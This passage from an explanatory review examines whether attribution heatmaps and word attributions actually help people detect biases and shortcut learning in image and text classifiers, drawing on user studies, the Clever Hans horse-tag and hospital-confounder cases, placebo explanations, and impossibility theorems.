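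*Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis by one of the researchers, concludes that heatmaps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. *VisionLogic* (2025) used the same procedure, with otters and beavers in place of the leaves, to test explanations that name visual concepts instead of locations. Its method uses ablation to check that a concept affects the decision. It had higher Utility than two older concept methods, and the difference was significant on every task except the foxes. This might be because the check made the explanations more faithful, but the methods also differed in other ways.

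### Identity words in hate-speech classifiers

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied a social bias and mostly did without human participants. They asked whether attributions could identify the individual comments on which a hate-speech classifier was biased. For each comment that mentioned a group, they swapped the group for another and measured how much the output changed:

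$$U(x) = \left| f(x) - \text{average of } f(x') \right|$$

$f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label for the original comment, and the average is over versions $x'$ that mention other groups instead. For example, suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, but 40% if the comment is about Christians and 50% if it is about Jews. The other versions average 45%, so the unfairness score is 25 percentage points.

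Wang and colleagues then applied 16 variants of attribution methods and recorded the largest attribution, positive or negative, on any identity word in the comment. A method detects bias well if this attribution correlates with the unfairness score across comments. They calculated the correlation separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values.

The table shows some results for race on one dataset. BERT is an older language model that the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B is a newer one that they simply asked whether each comment was toxic. Comprehensiveness is in percentage points, and higher is better.

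| Method | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, bias detection | Qwen3-4B, comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B, bias detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, signs removed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
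| Gradient, mean | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so a gradient method gives many values per word. The "mean" versions average these values, so positive and negative ones can cancel out, while the "length" versions combine their sizes and ignore the signs.

Wang and colleagues find no clear link between faithfulness and bias detection, and advise against choosing a method for fairness work by its faithfulness score. This fits the BERT results, where DecompX was the most faithful method on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency but detected bias less well than attention did. Across all 15 variants for BERT, the published scores give a rank correlation of −0.04 between comprehensiveness and bias detection. But for Qwen3-4B the same correlation is 0.56, so methods with higher comprehensiveness tended to detect bias better. The correlation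 between sufficiency and bias detection is about 0.2 for both models.

Comprehensiveness can miss what matters for finding a bias, as results for occlusion show. Occlusion here removes one word at a time and records how much the output falls. On BERT, ignoring the signs of these changes cut comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79 but slightly improved bias detection. Comprehensiveness fell because words that counted against the label now ranked alongside words that counted for it, and the effects of deleting both together largely cancelled out. The sizes of the attributions did not change, so the explanation still reflected how much the identity words mattered.

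The study's bias-detection score is a narrow measure of faithfulness, because it tests whether attributions on identity words match how much the output depends on them. Comprehensiveness tests all the words at once, and it masks words instead of swapping them. The results for BERT therefore show that an explanation can be faithful overall but not about the identity words, or the other way round. Occlusion may also have an advantage on the bias-detection score, because removing an identity word is similar to swapping it.

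A small experiment with people gave similarly mixed results. Six annotators saw explanations for 48 comments that the models had labelled correctly, and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the unfairness scores was 0.43 with signless Occlusion and 0.34 with ordinary Occlusion. It was only 0.12 with a gradient method, whose explanations the annotators found easiest to interpret. Nobody rated the predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell from this study how much any of the explanations helped.

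### Finding biased predictions and choosing fairer models

Attributions that were good at picking out biased predictions within one model did not reliably show which of several models was fairest. Wang and colleagues ranked models by their average attribution on identity words and compared this ranking with one based on unfairness on new comments. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the groups in some validation comments and measuring the change directly. The researchers suggest that training or prompting a model to be less biased also changes its attributions, which makes them hard to compare between models.

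The direct approach often takes less compute as well. Occlusion took about four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because the model had to process the comment again for each word removed. Swapping the group takes one extra run for each alternative group.

The researchers also used language models to judge 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about race. In one version, the judge labeled each prediction as biased or not. In another, it listed the five words that most influenced the prediction, and the prediction counted as biased if the list included an identity word. The researchers compared both versions with a simple rule that flagged as biased the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on identity words.

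| Who or what flagged the predictions | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Largest gradients | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no judgements were misleading, since the predictions it called biased were much fairer than the rest. Its word lists were better, and so were both kinds of judgement from the larger GPT-OSS-120B, but none did nearly as well as the gradients.

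The gradients may do well partly because they reflect the classifier's uncertainty, which has little to do with identity words. When a classifier's output is near the decision threshold, a small change to almost any word can move it a lot, so both the gradient on an identity word and the effect of swapping it would be large. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues got better results with raw attributions than with normalised ones, since normalising removes differences between comments in the overall size of their attributions. If so, a large gradient is partly evidence of uncertainty, and only indirectly evidence of bias.

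### Faithful heatmaps of a biased network

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether a network's explanations become more faithful when it is trained to rely less on a shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a cue that usually matched the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They trained networks in several ways meant to discourage use of the cue and applied six explanation methods to them. Like deletion, their measure of faithfulness tests whether the pixels with the highest attributions affect the output earliest and most.

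One kind of training included extra pictures with everything except the clothes masked out. When the background matched the clothing 95% of the time, this training made a ResNet-18 network less reliant on the background and more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds. But the faithfulness scores of all six explanation methods fell.

Conversely, heatmaps of a network that relies on the coloured square can be highly faithful, because they mark the square and removing it changes the output. A single square is also easy to mark, whereas a network that recognises clothes by their shape may use evidence spread over much of the picture. Someone who chose the network with the more faithful heatmaps might therefore choose the biased one.

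Training methods that penalised heatmap attributions outside the clothes increased the share of attribution on the clothes by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test whether people could find the shortcuts, so their results are not direct evidence about usefulness. The results do show that a higher faithfulness score does not indicate a less biased model.

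### Is faithfulness unnecessary, or badly measured?

One possible reading is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as long as it draws attention to the right thing in a form people can understand. The other is that faithfulness does matter, but deletion and similar measures are bad at detecting the kind of faithfulness that helps people.

The results for simple heatmaps support the view that explanations don't need to be faithful to reveal biases. A heatmap that highlights a coarse patch over the snow leaves out most of what the network computed, but people learn from it how to predict the network's answers. The gradients in the hate-speech study would also support this view if they detected bias mainly by detecting uncertainty.

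Colin and colleagues' control map did not improve people's performance, which is evidence against the idea that any plausible highlighting helps by making people look harder. To help on this task, a map had to have some connection to what the model did.

All six attribution methods use the model, so they may all have been faithful enough to give people a chance of finding the cue. Beyond that point, ease of reading could matter more than further gains in faithfulness. Colin and colleagues compared deletion with Utility only for these six methods. Including the control map would have widened the range of faithfulness and might have revealed a relationship.

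The control is an imperfect test, however, because it probably highlighted the animals, which stand out, more than the snow. A map that marked the snow without using the model might have helped users as much as Grad-CAM did, by leading them to suspect that the model relied on snow. It would also have scored well on deletion, which tests whether the marked pixels matter, regardless of how the map was made.

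On other tasks, an explanation may help without any connection to the model. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 online participants judged whether a classifier's labels were correct. Some saw a map of the most prominent object, which another network had produced without using the classifier. On ImageNet pictures, including some altered to fool the classifier, these participants were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4% for those who saw only the classifier's confidence. For ordinary photographs alone, the researchers estimate that all the heatmaps, including this one, improved accuracy by roughly two to four points. A map that shows where the bird is can help someone check the label "bee-eater", but it doesn't reveal what the classifier relied on.

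Nguyen and colleagues scored heatmaps by how well they overlapped with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The correlations between these scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. People sometimes cite this study as evidence that faithfulness doesn't predict usefulness, but the scores are closer to a measure of plausibility. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also found only weak correlations between automatic measures and people's ratings of explanations, but the ratings show what people thought of the explanations, not what they learned from them.

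There is more direct evidence that the problem lies in the measures. Different measures can produce opposite rankings, and the choice of replacement pixels can also change a ranking. Gupta and colleagues' central blob, which used neither the picture nor the network, scored well on insertion but badly on deletion. Shanklin and colleagues cite an earlier study that applied reliability tests from psychology and found that heatmap measures did not all measure the same kind of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness also seems to test the wrong claim when the question is only about identity words.

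Faithfulness probably matters for finding biases, but mainly faithfulness about the cue behind the bias. A faithfulness score for the whole input can miss this, and people also have to be able to understand the explanation. Deletion would be especially unhelpful for finding a model's centre bias, because it removes pixels without testing what happens when the object moves.

### Setting faithfulness instead of measuring it

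Researchers can separate the two readings by building explanations whose accuracy they already know. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. The researchers had created both the graphs and the classifications, so they knew which stretch of each graph determined the answer. They highlighted a stretch that overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more with the highlighting still shown.

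People did worse with 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct highlighting. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Accuracy therefore mattered when the researchers controlled it, which suggests that faithfulness has some effect. Small differences in faithfulness may still have little practical effect, and the differences between methods in other studies may often have been small.

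The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether inaccurate highlighting was still better than none. It also did not involve a bias. Baer and colleagues noticed that some participants predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The Utility score measures only how well people predict, so a high score doesn't guarantee that they have identified the cue.

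A better test would use two networks, one that relies on a planted cue and one that ignores it, with intervention tests to confirm the difference. The researchers would separately vary how accurately the heatmaps reflect reliance on the cue and how easy they are to read, and calculate the usual faithfulness scores for each heatmap. Participants, including a group with no heatmaps, would say what the network relied on and predict its answers after the cue changed.

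| If this is true | When heatmaps become less accurate about the cue but stay equally readable | Relation to the usual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness does not need faithfulness | People do about as well as before | Scores may fall, but people's results do not |
| The measures are poor | People do worse | Scores fail to follow the change |

If people did worse and the scores also fell, neither reading would be right, and the earlier studies probably compared too few methods or methods that were too similar. The network that ignores the cue is essential because, without it, a heatmap that always marks the cue, whatever the network has learned, would look as useful as an accurate one.

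## When do unfaithful explanations mislead people about bias?

A heatmap that always marks the same cue, whatever the network has learned, will be right about some networks and wrong about others. A user who believes it may report a bias that does not exist. An explanation can also omit a real cue, or reassure people without giving them any information about the model. In both cases, users may mistake a biased model for a sound one.

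### False alarms

Some image classifiers have built-in explanations. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree learn prototypes, which correspond to small parts of training pictures, and classify a new picture by how closely its parts resemble these prototypes. The user sees a patch of the new picture beside the matching patch from a training picture.

To draw the patch, the software takes a coarse grid of similarity scores from inside the network, enlarges it to the size of the picture, and cuts out the area around the cell with the highest score. This assumes that a cell's score depends only on the pixels directly beneath it, but in a deep network it may depend on the whole picture.

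Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, redrew the patches with two methods that trace the similarity score back to the pixels: a version of SmoothGrad, and Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), which was designed for prototype-based classifiers. They counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird.

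| Classifier | Background patches, original method | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |

With the original method, half of ProtoTree's patches showed background, so a user could reasonably have suspected that the model relied on it. In one example, the classifier appeared to match two tree branches, although it was also using the bird. The problem was smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because its pictures were cropped to the bird.

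The user could have found the mistake by covering the branches. When Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out up to 2% of a picture, starting with the pixels that ProtoTree's original method ranked highest, the similarity score kept 95% of its value on average, compared with 98% for random pixels and 65% for PRP's ranking. PRP was therefore much more faithful, though a patch on the bird doesn't prove that the background had no influence. The 16.6% of background patches that remained with VGG-19 may reflect some real reliance on the background.

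Word attributions can also raise false alarms. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained language models on a task with nothing to learn. Each input had 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) in random order, with a random label. One dataset used only full stops and commas, another mixed full stops with the words "table" and "the", and a third shuffled a set of different punctuation marks. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each on 8,000 examples per dataset. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

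The researchers then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest in 1,000 test inputs. If nothing favoured any position, each of the 20 positions should rank highest about equally often. They measured how far the results departed from this even distribution with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

| Method | Full stops and commas, BERT | Full stops and commas, ModernBERT | Shuffled punctuation, BERT | Shuffled punctuation, ModernBERT |
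|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Average of all six | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the input. On the shuffled punctuation, they showed almost no position bias but strongly favoured particular marks (a distance of 0.56). Someone who read hundreds of these explanations might conclude that the model relied on the opening word or on a certain mark, although neither helped predict the labels.

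Some of the pattern may come from the models, since a network can respond more strongly to its first token without having learned to do so from the labels. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so part of the pattern must come from the methods.

Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not identify plain gradients as the worst method. Both scores were close to zero for all six methods. They see this as a weakness of the measures, but the same result would have been enough to prevent a false alarm about bias. A ranking always has a top token, however little it matters, and a comprehensiveness of at most 0.01 means that deleting the top token hardly changed the output. Comparing the methods would have given users another reason for doubt, because the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference, for both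 models on all three datasets.

In a more natural task, the models learned to recognise statements about causes almost perfectly. Each passage had three sentences, which the researchers presented in every possible order. In ModernBERT's attributions for causal passages, the preference for certain sentence positions ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. These distances over three positions are not directly comparable with distances over 20, but artefacts may well matter less when the model has a strong signal to explain.

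The clearest false alarms come from a network that could not use part of each picture. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a version of VGG-16 with some of its weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, could not affect its output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

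Grad-CAM nevertheless highlights the strip, because it applies one averaged weight to the whole of each feature map. Suppose a feature map responds to dogs and has three cells, the lowest of which lies in the blind strip. The picture has a dog at the top and a clearer one at the bottom:

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM (activation × average gradient) | HiResCAM (activation × own gradient) |
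|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bottom, blind | 8 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM's heatmap is brightest over the dog the network can't use. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, correctly assigns that dog a value of zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eight such methods on pictures with one object in the strip and another of the same class above it. For each heatmap, they divided the square root of the summed squared values in the strip by the same quantity for the whole picture. The result was 22.7% for Grad-CAM, between 19.9% and 51.7% for six other methods, and zero for HiResCAM.

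If a photographer's watermark were in the strip, Grad-CAM could highlight it and suggest a bias that the network cannot have. Grad-CAM passed the earlier test of randomising a network's weights, so passing that test doesn't rule out this kind of artefact. Few networks in ordinary use are completely blind to a strip of the image, but many use the same feature differently in different places, which can cause a milder version of the problem.

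As with the central heatmaps of untrained networks, the user could not tell from these explanations alone that they are misleading. She would have to change the highlighted part, for example by painting over the strip, and see that the output stays exactly the same.

### Missed biases

A heatmap can mark only what is in the picture, so it cannot show when a model uses the absence of something as a cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures. It then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Applying Grad-CAM to a misclassified sheep could not reveal the reason, because the picture had no patch to highlight. A user could see from the mistakes that something was wrong, but would have to look at the training pictures to find the patch.

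Correct answers can hide a similar bias. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) pasted a ball into every picture of a cat and trained networks to tell cats from dogs. One network, an EfficientNet, was 99% accurate on such pictures but only 74% accurate when the cats had no ball.

On the cat pictures, attributions exposed the bias. The cat's share of attribution was 0.7–0.9 for networks trained without balls and 0.2–0.5 for the biased ones, while the ball's share rose from at most about 0.1 to 0.3–0.8. All four attribution methods showed a significant shift towards the ball. They did much better here than on the translucent watermark, perhaps because the cat and a ball beside it are easier to separate.

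The heatmaps for the dog pictures did not reveal the bias, because most of the attribution was still on the dog, much as in the unbiased networks. But when the researchers replaced the most highlighted areas with random pixels, the biased EfficientNet's score fell by 0.01 or less on average, compared with 0.18–0.36 for the unbiased one. The biased network had probably learned to answer "dog" whenever there was no ball. Someone who checked only the dog pictures would have seen sensible heatmaps, even though the network hardly used the dog.

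An explanation can also highlight a cue that people can't recognise. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans using features that people cannot see. They therefore compare attributions statistically across many images instead of inspecting them one by one. People often miss even visible cues when they don't expect them. Researchers have also deliberately built models whose explanations hide a bias.

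### Why some attributions cannot rule out a bias

A better attribution method may not solve the problem, because a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what any complete and linear method, such as SHAP, can guarantee. A model with a single feature shows why.

Suppose a lender's model gives a risk score based on age alone, and the baseline is the average score of applicants aged 30, 40 and 50. With only one feature, completeness settles the attribution, which must be the applicant's score minus the baseline. For an applicant aged 40, three quite different models then get the same attribution:

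| Age | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attribution to age at 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A ignores age, model B penalises older applicants and model C penalises younger ones. A rule for deciding whether a model depends on age gets the same number from all three, so it must treat them alike. If it answers "yes" with probability $p$, it is right about model B with probability $p$ and right about model A with probability $1-p$. In general,

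$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

where sensitivity is the rule's worst success rate on models that have the behaviour in question, and specificity is its worst success rate on models that don't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

These three models are linear, and a user who knew this could learn more from a different applicant. For someone aged 50, the attributions would be 0, 10 and −10. This doesn't work if the model can be nonlinear. Such a model might give a score of 60 at age 50, and its score might rise, fall or stay flat between ages 48 and 52, while changes at other ages keep the average at 50. The attribution is 10 in each case, so it doesn't show whether a slightly older applicant would get a different score.

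Linearity extends the argument to models that add up one function for each of many features, because the same construction works for each feature.

The theorem holds only if the class of possible models is rich enough. Functions made of many straight pieces, which ReLU networks can produce, are enough. The baseline must also give some weight to inputs outside the range the user is asking about, so that changes there can compensate for changes inside it. The result applies to identifying spurious features and to recourse, which means finding what an applicant should change to get a different decision.

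The theorem does not cover some questions. If the user knows that the model is linear, an attribution can reveal the slope, as it did for the applicant aged 50. Gradients are not complete, and they correctly describe the effect of a very small change. The lender could also query the model repeatedly, without any attribution, entering ages from 35 to 45 with everything else unchanged to see how the score changes.

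However, a gradient that accurately describes the effect of tiny changes can miss a bias that starts at a threshold. Suppose the model adds 20 points to the risk score of everyone over 45. Its gradient at age 40 is zero, which is accurate but doesn't reveal the jump. Günther and colleagues use gradients of such step-shaped functions as an example of an uninformative explanation.

Correlated features also cause problems for anyone who reads only the top of a ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, two equally accurate models may divide their reliance differently between income and postcode, so chance can determine which feature ranks higher. A lender who audited one trained copy and then deployed another might never see postcode ranked first.

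Schaaf and colleagues' ball example shows that attributions can still reveal a bias in networks that people actually train. But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem means that an attribution near zero cannot by itself show that a model is unbiased. If a biased model gets such an attribution, the user wouldn't notice the error from the explanation, because an unbiased model would get an identical one.

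### Explanations as placebos

An explanation can reassure people without containing any specific information. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go first at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the person gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

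*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek et al., 2019) describes a similar study using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but it recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutrients, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

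| Explanation | Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (out of 5) | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebo | 4 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 5 | 4 of 10 |

Participants given placebos generally agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were just right, so most apparently did not notice how empty they were. But with only ten people per group, a split of four to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the placebo had no effect.

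A larger experiment did not find the same increase in satisfaction. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had about 100 online workers practise chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves. One group received placebo explanations like "This move is the most advantageous", another received real ones, such as that the move attacked the king and rook at once, and a third received none. All three groups were about equally satisfied. The researchers suggest that reading the messages may have annoyed people.

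The difference appeared when participants had to solve new puzzles alone. On a measure that combined speed and number of moves, people who had seen real explanations scored 0.129, significantly higher than the placebo group's 0.102. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly different from the score of the group with real ones. Testing what people had learned therefore detected the empty explanations, which asking how satisfied they were would not have done.

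Other results are mixed too. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several placebo studies, including one in which placebos strongly increased agreement with a classifier and another in which they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. One study it describes measured perceived bias directly and found that empty explanations for removing online posts made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. So it would be premature to assume that any explanation from a machine makes people overlook a bias.

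Language models can produce much more convincing text than "because the algorithm needs it". In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of 25 people a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw the model's own reasoning or a summary of it, others saw an argument for the answer written afterwards by a different model, and another group saw arguments for and against the answer.

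| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that an argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, while the model's reasoning did not raise it at all. Both had a larger effect on acceptance of correct answers. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right.

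More worryingly, participants said in 83.0% of cases that the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written that argument without access to how the AI produced the answer. A user looking for a bias could easily take such an argument as evidence about the model that gave the answer.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of electricity forecasts, with language models in place of human readers. The explanations raised the readers' confidence but did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo control showed that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. On one task, the explanations also seemed to make the readers worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal inputs. Language models may not react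 as people do, so this is only indirect evidence about human users.

Comparing responses may help people notice a false explanation, but most users see only one explanation at a time. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted language models' responses regardless of the kind of explanation given, but trusted those with false explanations less when they could rank several responses side by side.

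### Which error costs more?

If an explanation suggests a bias the model doesn't have, the user can check for it. For example, if she suspects that the model identifies a bird by the branches behind it, she can cover the branches, and she will lose a few minutes if she is wrong. She has no reason to check if the explanation misses a real bias, so the model may go on refusing loans or misreading X-rays until somebody notices the pattern some other way.

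The invented figures for centre bias show how this affects the choice of explanation. Out of 100 classifiers, 20 have the bias. As before, a bright centre appears for 90% of these and 60% of the others, and a clear excess over the random-weight control for 70% and 10%. Suppose that a test always gives the right answer, and count the cost of missing a bias in tests:

| When the user tests | Tests | Biases missed | Total cost if a missed bias costs 5 tests | Total cost if it costs 50 tests |
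|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear excess over the control | 22 | 6 | 52 | 322 |
| Bright centre | 66 | 2 | 76 | 166 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Relying on the excess over the control is the best policy only if missing a bias does fairly little harm. If missing a bias is as bad as having to run 50 tests, relying on the plain heatmap is better despite its 48 false alarms, and testing every classifier without looking at a heatmap is better still.

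False alarms do little harm only if the user does the test. A developer who skips it might abandon a sound network, and someone who has followed up dozens of false alarms may stop testing and then miss a real bias.

People can test classifiers only for biases that somebody has thought of. Explanations may be one of the few sources of ideas about other biases, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms. Reassuring explanations need more caution. If a user was already planning to test whether the dog's position matters, a heatmap that highlights only the dog is not a good enough reason to cancel the test.

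## How is a bias that an explanation suggests confirmed?

An intervention test checks a suspected bias by changing only the suspected cue in the input and measuring how the output changes. For example, a user can move the dog in a picture off-centre and see whether the classifier's output changes. In some of the best-known discoveries of biased classifiers, researchers noticed a cue in heatmaps, then showed that it mattered by editing pictures or retraining networks. People who describe these discoveries often credit the heatmaps with both finding the cue and showing that it mattered.

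### The photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One classifier was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small-scale patterns in eight overlapping areas of the picture. They were almost equally good at ranking pictures of horses above other pictures. The neural network's average precision, a score for this ranking, was 81.6 out of 100, and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5.

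The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the parts of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. For the neural network, LRP highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher classifier, it often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small copyright tag. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags in years of using the collection. The Fisher classifier's heatmaps were blurry because LRP could not trace its output to single pixels, so it spread each value evenly over a patch, but they were accurate enough to draw attention to the corner.

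Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised a horse once the tag was removed from the picture, and it classified a sports car on a meadow as a horse once the tag was added. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

These demonstrations on single pictures show that the tag can decide an answer, but not how often it does. The best evidence of how often is that the Fisher classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with tags than of those without. The neural network did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the tagged pictures, which came from one website, were not easier for some other reason.

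### Signs of the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The X-ray reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so recognising the hospital would help a network a lot in predicting the diagnosis.

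The study's heatmaps came from a separate network that the researchers had trained to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals, and its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heatmaps showed how a network could tell the hospitals apart, but they didn't show that the pneumonia network did so.

The evidence about the pneumonia network came from its outputs. Zech and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals together, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

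The researchers then retrained the network on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, hospitals in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
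| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new patients from the same hospitals. The advantage disappeared on X-rays from Indiana, although those figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays showed pneumonia. This is good evidence that networks learn to use the hospital as a cue when it predicts the diagnosis in their training data. It doesn't show which features of the X-rays they used to identify the hospital.

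DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested one such sign directly in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks the same way as several recently published COVID-19 detectors, with all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore perfectly predicted the label in training. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that identify the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two collections.

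To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative X-rays. Markers more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and those more common in negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

Without a test like this, a highlighted marker shows only that the model may rely on it. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) reports heatmaps that highlight heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, and describes them as "possibly" showing reliance on shortcuts. The suspicion is reasonable, since *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that influence medical models.

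### Finding a recurring cue in many heatmaps

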